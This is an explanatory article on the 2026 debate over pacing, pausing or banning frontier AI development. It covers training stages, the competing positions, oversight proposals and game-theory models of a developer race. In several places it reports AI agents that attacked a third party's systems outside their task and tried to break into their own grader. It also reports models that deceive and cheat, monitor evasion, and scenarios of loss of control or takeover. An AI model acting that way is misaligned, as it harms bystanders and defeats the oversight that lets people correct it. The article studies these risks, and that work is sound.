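# Competition between AI developers and states, and the pace of advanced AI development

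## What the dispute is about and who the competitors are

Since 2023, researchers, company executives and governments have argued over how fast companies should develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The argument concerns frontier developers, the handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, that train the most capable AI models of their time. Several of their chief executives now ask for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work and oversight can keep up. Some of their critics want a complete stop, while Donald Trump, the US president, wants no slowdown.

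The newspaper Business Standard explained in September 2026 that a slowdown in AI development may suit every developer if all join in, but that a single company will struggle to keep one up if it believes a rival is still accelerating. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement signed by employees of frontier developers, describes the same pressure on countries.

### How developers build a model, and where they could slow down

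Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a simplified account of how AI models are developed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A developer builds a very large computer, uses it to train a model on a huge, unsorted body of data, and then applies further techniques to draw out the model's latent abilities.

The large training run is called pretraining. The model predicts the next token (a short piece of text), and the training procedure compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to reduce the error. The pretraining loss is the average error on text the developer kept out of training. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity, and lower is better. On a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A recent model at about 0.76 began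 to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, which is much of why people who worry about pace look at pretraining first.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then finetune it on examples of the behaviour they want and train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, happens during these two steps, as does a good deal of capability growth. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.

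Testing and internal use come next, and they overlap. Staff and outside assessors test the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, while the developer's own researchers may already be working with it. Internal use affects the pace of development because models now write code and run experiments for their successors. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, and it is "full" when no people are involved. OpenAI says the full form is not happening today, according to Business Standard. Finally, the developer releases the model to selected customers, to the public through a paid service, or as open weights, which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall.

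A delay has a different effect at each of these points. Postponing pretraining holds back the new capability. Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it moved the pretraining of its next model to January, a delay of at least six weeks; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident prompted the decision (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for part of the lost time (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). A developer can also suspend the training and testing of its existing models, as OpenAI did with its most capable ones in September. Or it can set a fixed waiting period before it uses a new model to build that model's successors, and Anthropic is trying one of 14 days.

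Of these measures, delaying a release limits capability the least, because the developer still has the model and its staff can keep using it for research. Press reports confuse delaying a release with delaying training. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* first describes Anthropic as delaying a model's release, but later describes it as delaying pretraining.

How much each measure would slow progress depends on what drives it, and the companies' accounts of that differ somewhat. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used OpenAI's published figures and found that the loss had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times the earlier rate of 0.022. Amodei, writing about AI progress in general, attributes the recent acceleration mainly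 to AI's growing role in building AI. Pachocki attributes most of OpenAI's drop to long-running research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. If he is right, a waiting period would have slowed OpenAI's pretraining progress only a little so far, although he thinks AI could conceivably produce a flood of pretraining advances as early as 2027.

### The competitors

The leading American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021; Google, whose Gemini models come from its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and has since merged into his rocket company SpaceX. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, several of which publish their models' weights. These companies compete for customers, capital and researchers. Nvidia,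 the American chip designer, supplies most of the processors that the American firms use to train their models, so it is involved in many of the negotiations, though it is not a rival in the same sense.

A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. The American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". He announced it eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so the company now also has outside shareholders to answer to.

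The most important rivalry between states is between the United States and China. Trump has made winning it a top economic and security priority, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV. Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies regard the executives' warnings as overblown or self-serving, and that China is pursuing its own AI governance. Washington also restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. The length of the American lead is uncertain, but it matters because it limits how long the United States could slow down alone and still be ahead.

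Rivalry might lower or raise safety effort, meaning the time, money and capability that a developer gives up to make a system safe. In a race to the bottom, rivals cut safety effort because each fears losing to one that cuts it. In a race to the top, they raise it because staff, customers or the public reward them for it. Amodei gives recruitment as an example of a race to the top in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then take an interest in the practice. He is describing his own firm's strategy, so the example is more useful for showing how the mechanism works than for judging how strong it is. He also grants that the race to the bottom is real and that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. In OpenAI's *People must remain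 in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, ask for limits but also say that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power.

### Pacing, pause and ban

Pacing means slowing AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders should confirm that they do. He says explicitly that he does not mean a halt to training or technical progress.

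A pause is a temporary stop to the training or release of models above some level. The best-known proposal for one is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in March 2023. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly. They did not ask for an end to AI research in general. No leading developer stopped, and Musk founded xAI that year.

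Amodei now says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He writes that studying alignment on the models of the time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a strong objection to using the time for laboratory work, but a weaker one to the letter's other proposals for those six months, which were to write shared safety rules, subject to outside audit, and to build public institutions faster, because neither task needed stronger models.

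Advocates of a pause now ask for more than six months. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China seems set on racing, he wants development to resume as slowly as it can without the United States losing to China.

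Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such AI is usually called superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in all areas.

These positions overlap more than their names suggest. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a common limit, a measured capability level they won't pass until stated safeguards exist. This amounts to pacing if the safeguards are ready by the time developers reach the limit, a pause if they are late, and in effect a ban if they are never developed.

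### Private and public oversight

AI development needs oversight at any pace, and private oversight depends on what companies agree to. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. The developer writes and applies these rules, and can amend them. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer. Amodei compares this arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside the staff. The comparison somewhat overstates the evaluator's authority, because a bank supervisor answers to a regulator with legal powers, while an evaluator admitted voluntarily has only the access the company grants.

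Public oversight, through law, regulators and treaties, can bind developers that would rather not take part. For this reason Amodei, who has committed Anthropic to several measures unilaterally, says only legislation can secure general compliance. Governments' resources for oversight vary widely. According to the Associated Press, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models and advises ministers, has an annual budget about eight times the roughly $10 million its American counterpart receives.

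The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, falls between the two kinds because a government convened it, but the companies carry it out and no law requires them to. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to "aim" to have board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027.

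### From March 2023 to December 2026

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023 and, in October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that 1,134 employees of frontier developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to help build the tools for a slowdown, though not yet to impose one; the number of signatories later reached 1,171. Amodei published his first essay on 12 September, after a summer in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within days, and Trump dismissed the idea. On 22 November Pachocki proposed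 common limits based on pretraining loss. On 30 November Amodei published an essay with principles for legislation, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described it as a "Part Two". Altman and Brockman called for limits on superintelligence a few hours after the essay appeared, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an agreement among the G20 countries. The accord's signatories met White House officials on 3 December to set the dates for carrying it out.

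### Four claims in dispute

Most of the disagreement is about four claims, and people accept different combinations of them. Lifland and Amodei, for example, both fear a loss of control but disagree about how much time would help and whether a pause is possible.

1. Competition lowers safety effort. Formal models can show under which assumptions this follows, and experiments can show whether people in a simulated race behave that way. The conduct of companies is more direct evidence but harder to read, because outsiders seldom see what a developer spent on safety and never see what it would have spent without rivals. OpenAI reported a "real competitive cost" from its September pause, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The pause is evidence that competition does not rule out restraint, but the size of the cost rests on the company's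 word.

2. More time before the most capable systems arrive would lower the risk from them. The evidence to look for is what safety researchers have achieved in comparable periods, what developers do with the delays they take, and what people lose when the benefits of AI come later. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that many years are necessary.

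3. Developers and governments can slow down without losing the lead to someone worse. Measurements of the gaps between companies and countries bear on this, as do methods for verifying an agreement and the record of earlier technologies that rivals tried to restrain. Part of the claim is not empirical at all, since people disagree about who would be worse: Amodei has authoritarian states in mind, while others may fear a careless company at home.

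4. Advanced AI systems could escape human control. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their intentions. Incidents, controlled tests and expert judgement all bear on it, but the incidents and tests involve present systems and the claim is about later ones. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. That describes a missing assurance, and the institute called its own belief that capabilities could outrun control highly uncertain. Altman and Brockman raise a possibility that alignment tests alone could not exclude, that a perfectly aligned system might still be beyond human control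 because people could no longer understand it.

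## The arguments for a measured pace, for a halt and for speed

### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed in 2026. One is the recent acceleration, which he says began around the summer. The other is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he worries about a more capable swarm with the same aims. He thinks that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

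His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Capability is growing faster than people's ability to understand and control it.
2. Today's models, unlike those of 2023, can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study in them what goes wrong and how to prevent it.
3. An extra year or two of such study, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.
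4. If developers slow down together, none of them loses its commercial position and the United States keeps its lead.

So developers should slow down together. In his second essay, Amodei adds the premise that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, though people talk as if the chance were fixed. He thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices.

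Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the employees' statement, on how he would use the extra time (*The Pacing of the Frontier*). Thomas would work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and on stronger ways to restrain models that misbehave. He would also give independent auditors practice and prepare for biological attacks. Much of this is institutional work, which depends more on calendar time than on better models.

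The economist Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, wants delays for a different reason. Until recently, people built models slowly enough to leave gaps between releases, during which researchers probed each new model and everyone else repaired their defences. Once AI does all the research, he expects a jump like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, which took months, to happen at least every 24 hours. He wants developers to restore the gaps deliberately. His argument doesn't depend on his forecast of when this will happen, which looks unreliable. His regression on release dates gives roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027, but Anthropic won't start its next pretraining run until that month.

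Some supporters of pacing want less of a slowdown than the word suggests. Dean Ball, another signatory, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published two months after the pause letter, had already suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much capability grows each year. The suggestion applied to future systems. OpenAI thought the risks of the models of that time were comparable to those of other internet technologies, so it did not disagree with Amodei about 2023.

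The main objection is that a year or two is far too short. Lifland does not believe researchers are that close to knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI does some of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that competent engineering and moderate caution will be enough. Part of this disagreement is about how much risk to accept. A year of research might halve a large risk and still leave one that Lifland would find intolerable.

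### Why alignment might not be enough

Amodei wants time to solve alignment, whereas Altman and Brockman worry about what happens if researchers do solve it. In OpenAI's November statement, Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they no longer understood it, and ask for a limit on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limit could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people themselves become more capable. In a post quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, Altman says that alignment and the ability to monitor models will limit progress for now, but that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

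People could lose effective control of even a perfectly aligned AI system, because they can only form intentions about things they understand. Such a system does what people intend, so it will let them correct it if they intend to be able to. But an owner who approves every proposal because he can't follow any of them can no longer make use of his right to refuse.

Competition could produce the same result gradually. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture whose author speaks only for himself, describes a company whose AI systems research, negotiate and manufacture better than people do, even with AI's help. If human involvement only slows the business down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to give up control to the AI systems. When the whole economy does this, people lose their place in it even though no system has disobeyed anyone. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman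 warns of AI takeover*, Altman and Brockman say they strongly oppose such a gradual handover and that preventing one means taking competitive pressure into account.

The proposed limit is hard to apply, though, because AI capability is uneven. A model may prove theorems that mathematicians cannot and still fail at work that an office junior can do. There is therefore no single measure of how much smarter than people a model is, and OpenAI concedes that any standard will require some judgement. The statement is also in some tension with itself, because it supports competition among many companies, and competition is what drives the handover in the lecture. It relies on shared standards to stop the more careful companies from losing out.

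### The arguments for a halt

The mathematician Olle Häggström argues that developers should stop until someone knows at what level of capability people lose control, because the loss could be irreversible and a slower developer would still reach that level later. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50, and replied that the car needs to stop. After the second essay, which offered a 14-day waiting period, he decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

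Modelling by Lifland's group suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this slightly understates the delay. He considers many years of slowdown necessary, far longer than the American lead over China, so he puts great weight on an international agreement. An early American stop would also show China that the offer of an agreement was serious.

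In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers cannot choose what an AI will end up wanting, because they grow it through training and do not design what is inside. They argue that a superintelligence that wanted something even slightly wrong would kill everyone in pursuing it, leaving no chance to try again. They therefore want a worldwide halt and think it hardly matters who builds superintelligence first.

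Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, rejects the idea that powerful AI is inherently dangerous. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), he describes the likely disaster as an AI system that behaves like a cancer and evades other AI monitors long enough to do great harm, for example with biological weapons. He argues that companies can lower that risk by paying for more monitoring during training, or by waiting when a situation looks dangerous. (Mechanize, a company then recruiting software engineers, sponsored the post; he says his views are independent of it.) Like Amodei, he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether a builder's care can change the odds of disaster much.

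Advocates of a halt also doubt that anyone could administer a measured pace. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating AI one model at a time will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. In their view, dangerous development would then continue with official approval. This is a serious objection to rules that make progress depend on a safety test. It has less force against a fixed waiting period, which requires only a judgement that a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, though that judgement can also be contentious.

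Amodei's best reply to Häggström is that researchers learn about the dangers as they build more advanced models. He could not have learned about deceptive agents from the models of 2023, and perhaps researchers in 2026 can't learn about the next danger from the models of 2026. But this supports moving on only after researchers have learned what they can from the present models, which he calls an almost endless source of insight. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host, points out that researchers could keep studying today's models even if companies built nothing more powerful (Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*). So Amodei's case for using the time well also supports stopping, at least for a while. To reject a halt, he needs his other reasons: he calls a halt infeasible, he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, and he values the benefits of AI.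 He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Amodei defends staying at the front, although this speeds up the whole field, because a leader has more power to pull others towards good practice. Mowshowitz objects to this bargain. On his reading, Anthropic races to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top in good practice, and draws its rivals into both races. He says this is "not a great deal" if even the best company's practice falls far short of what safety requires. Amodei weakens his defence in a footnote, where he grants that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Anthropic's public position is not entirely consistent on this point. Shapira (2026), in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, lists a September article by Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy,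 titled "You can't do safety from second place".

### The arguments for speed

People who favor speed have different arguments, some of which conflict. The simplest is that people die every day of diseases that advanced AI will cure, so each month of delay means more deaths. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes this argument seriously and thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Rodriguez answers that a limit on new models takes nothing away from anyone, because people could keep using the current ones. She thinks these could transform science and medicine by themselves, and that nobody is close to using them fully. Her point reduces the harm of delay but doesn't eliminate it, because some cures may need stronger models. Economists have tried to weigh the lives lost by waiting against the risk avoided.

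#### Overhang

Another argument is that a pause makes later progress more abrupt, because developers build up an overhang, a stock of computing power and research ideas that they have not yet put into a model. Altman used this argument in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023 as a reason for preferring that advanced AI arrive soon. Suppose that the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year, and that better algorithms double what developers get out of it. The effective size of the largest run then grows fourfold a year. Without a pause, developers can look for new dangers at each fourfold step. If they stop training for three years while chip production and research continue, the first run afterwards can be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as large as the last one before the pause, and nobody will have seen models of the sizes in between.

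The stock of chips and ideas that builds up during a pause depends on which activities the pause covers. The 2023 letter proposed pausing only training, and only for six months. Lifland wants AI research and development to stop too, which would keep new ideas from accumulating. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not train with them, though they would still need many to serve customers and could switch those to training later. Governments could manage whatever stock remained by raising the permitted size of a training run in steps, so that developers still passed through the intermediate models. The danger is greatest if a pause collapses suddenly, because then nobody controls the restart. The argument is therefore strongest against pauses that people do not expect to hold.

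Developers may face a jump of this kind even without a pause. In Mowshowitz's collection, Hammond says that most of the recent gains came from longer reinforcement learning on older computing clusters, and that companies are about to switch on clusters many times larger.

#### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry gets control of the rules that should restrain it. Some argue that the leading AI companies would write any limit on the pace of development, that complying would cost them less than it would cost newcomers, and that the limit would therefore protect their position. Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional, writes in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* that if a model with a given capability needs a given certificate, the rule freezes the ranking of companies on the day it takes effect. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere,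 calls the proposed coordination "a cartel by any other name", and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, says that AI companies stress security problems because they plan to sell security products. Both remarks appear in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, asks why companies that fear superintelligence need a law to stop them from building it when they could simply agree not to. He says that demanding their preferred rules first would look like "blackmail of the public". The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had already given the usual answer, that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Sacks also thinks that liability, the duty to pay for harm, already makes unsafe AI expensive. Sinha replies that liability applies only after the damage is done and that nobody can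 insure against a catastrophe. Another argument for leaving safety to the market is that customers will abandon misbehaving agents, but this doesn't cover the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's agents attacked a third party.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, starts from nearly the same suspicion of the companies as Sacks but opposes his preference for speed. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but objects that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, since the government would require every company to do what Anthropic already does (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). He concludes that the state should regulate the industry more strictly and not let it dictate the rules.

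The evidence for the capture argument is mixed. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, and Sinha points out that companies don't usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. But Charlie Bullock of the legal group LawAI says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models (Common Dreams). A company's motive is a reason to look closely at who writes the rules and whom they exempt, but it isn't evidence about whether the company's models are dangerous, and it can't show that there should be no rules. Supporters of pacing also fear concentrated power. Hammond expects it to result from an uncoordinated surge in capability, because whoever got there first would be so far ahead.

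#### Doubts that current methods lead anywhere dangerous

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, holds that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence and has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts the idea of superintelligence. In a letter that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes and answers, Pinker argues that intelligence is not a quantity that one can extrapolate from animals through clever people to an all-knowing machine. He says that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

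Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, says he needs no such theory. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point a model will surpass humans. He adds that Pinker has been doubting the next step since about GPT-2, in 2019. This is a fair answer to the claim that intelligence can't increase, but it is weaker against the point about experiments, because a system that has to wait for laboratory results may gain power more slowly than it gains intelligence.

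If the doubters are right, that weakens the case for a halt more than the case for pacing. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion depends on superintelligence. Amodei's botnet would require only badly supervised agents that are very good at hacking, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had much of that skill. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, but that is a much larger event than what Amodei predicts for the coming year. And if progress is about to stall anyway, a speed limit would do little harm, because developers would rarely reach it.

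### "If we stop, others will build it"

People on nearly every side make this argument. Decker applies it to companies, arguing that safety takes money and time that only a company with a lead can spare, and that if the leaders pause, the companies behind catch up and everyone takes more risks. Scott Alexander supports a worldwide pause but opposes a campaign for companies to stop alone and raise the alarm, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. If everything else fails, Alexander would have the more careful companies build dangerous AI with as long a lead as they can get, use the lead to work on safety, and release the system at the last possible moment before a less careful rival overtakes them. Amodei applies the argument only to states. He rejects a pause partly because authoritarian governments might then develop advanced AI first,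 but he says his race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Each version of the argument works only if the rivals are close, nothing we do would make them stop too, and they would be less careful than we are.

People can roughly measure how close rivals are. A lead of six months allows a delay of six months, less whatever margin the leader wants to keep. Alberto, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic have pulled away from everyone else and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to end the West's dominance. If so, each of those two companies has one close rival, and the head of that rival has publicly agreed that developers should slow down. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, and adds that the United States has other ways to hold China back. However, the gap depends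 partly on what the leader does. Amodei has admitted that a company in front accelerates the field, which implies that some rivals are close because they learned from the leader.

Nobody can know whether rivals would carry on regardless if one company stopped, except by trying it. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, therefore proposes a conditional pause. A company announces that it has stopped training more capable models, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows (Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*). The most it can lose is the time it spends waiting. He also thinks that if one company stops, others can stop more easily, so rivals are not in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on whatever the other does. He acknowledges the weak point, which is that a company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence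 whether its rivals were following, and companies seldom act on such evidence. In August, Mowshowitz did not agree that the danger already justified stopping alone, but he was much less sure of his view than he had been two weeks earlier.

The question of whether rivals would be less careful is only partly factual. An outsider can compare how two companies test their models and how well they guard them, but whether a careless American company is worse than a careful Chinese one also depends on what you think each would do with the power AI gives it. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says that Alexander's plan and an openly nationalist call for America to win amount to the same argument, that AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should accelerate (Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*). He acknowledges that their tone and motives differ greatly.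 But a rival can reason the same way, and if both sides do, each will see the other racing and take that as proof that it was right to race.

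## Game-theory models of a race between developers

If each side takes the other's racing as proof that it must race too, the two may be stuck racing, or they may only distrust each other. Game theory helps to tell these cases apart. A modeller writes down what each player can do and what each gets from every combination of choices, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. These models can show what would have to be true for rivalry to lower safety effort at real companies, but they cannot measure how much it does.

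### A race between two developers

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Two developers race to build the same powerful system, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If a careful developer wins, its system causes a disaster with probability 5%. If a fast one wins, the probability is 30%. When both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. When only one is fast, it wins 80% of the time. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets L, unless there is a disaster, in which case both get nothing.

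Suppose that L = 20.

- If both are careful, each can expect (100 + 20) / 2 = 60 when there is no disaster, so each gets 0.95 × 60 = 57.
- If only one is fast, it gets 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56 from the cases it wins and 0.2 × 0.95 × 20 = 3.8 from those it loses, 59.8 in all. The careful one gets 0.2 × 0.95 × 100 = 19 plus 0.8 × 0.7 × 20 = 11.2, or 30.2.
- If both are fast, each gets 0.7 × 60 = 42.

Each developer gets a higher payoff by going fast, whether its rival is careful (59.8 versus 57) or fast (42 versus 30.2). The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers go fast and get 42 each, although each would get 57 if both were careful.

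If the loser gets 60 instead and nothing else changes, two careful developers get 0.95 × 80 = 76 each. If only one developer is fast, it gets 56 + 0.2 × 0.95 × 60 = 67.4, and its careful rival gets 19 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 60 = 52.6. Two fast developers get 0.7 × 80 = 56 each.

| A developer's payoff | L = 20 | L = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 57 | 76 |
| Fast against a careful rival | 59.8 | 67.4 |
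| Careful against a fast rival | 30.2 | 52.6 |
| Both fast | 42 | 56 |

With L = 60, a developer does best to be careful if its rival is careful, and still does best to be fast if its rival is fast. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two equilibria, one with both developers careful and one with both fast, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. Being careful instead of fast gains a developer 8.6 if its rival is careful and loses it 3.4 if its rival is fast. The developers therefore don't need much trust, since care is the better choice whenever the chance of a careful rival is above 3.4 / 12, or about 28%.

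The game is a prisoner's dilemma for any L below about 30 and an assurance game from there to about 76. Above 76, care is best whatever the rival does. An agreement to share the gains, made before anyone knows who will win, can therefore weaken the temptation to cut corners, even if nobody can inspect the developers' laboratories. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies a race model to a promise of this kind, in which companies commit to give away part of any extreme profits. Somebody would have to enforce that promise against a winner that may by then be very powerful.

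*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return for the leader sharing other discoveries before the race is over. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

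Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety), and its capability c is drawn uniformly between 0 and µ. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If µ is large, differences in capability affect who wins much more than differences in safety.

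A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works. The number e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. (In the two-developer example, e is 0.8 when L = 20 and 0.4 when L = 60.)

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

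s = µ / (en),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. More enmity lowers safety because losing hurts more. More teams lower it because a team pays for its own corner-cutting only when it wins, and in a large field it seldom does. Economists have since found a related effect in the way companies divide their resources. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors show that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

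The result depends on what teams know about each other's capability. If each team knows only its own, the weak teams take the risks, because they can't win otherwise. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must reduce its own safety below s − Δ, which makes its expected payoff slightly less than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore isn't worth it as long as s is at most Δ/e, which is the highest level of safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. When Δ is very small, the leader takes almost no precautions.

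With µ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but the other patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams lower the risk because the winner of a large field is seldom a weak team. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the race is safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

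Armstrong and colleagues thought the first column described the AI research of 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. It describes the present less well because developers now publish test results and even their pretraining losses. The choice is now mostly between the other two columns.

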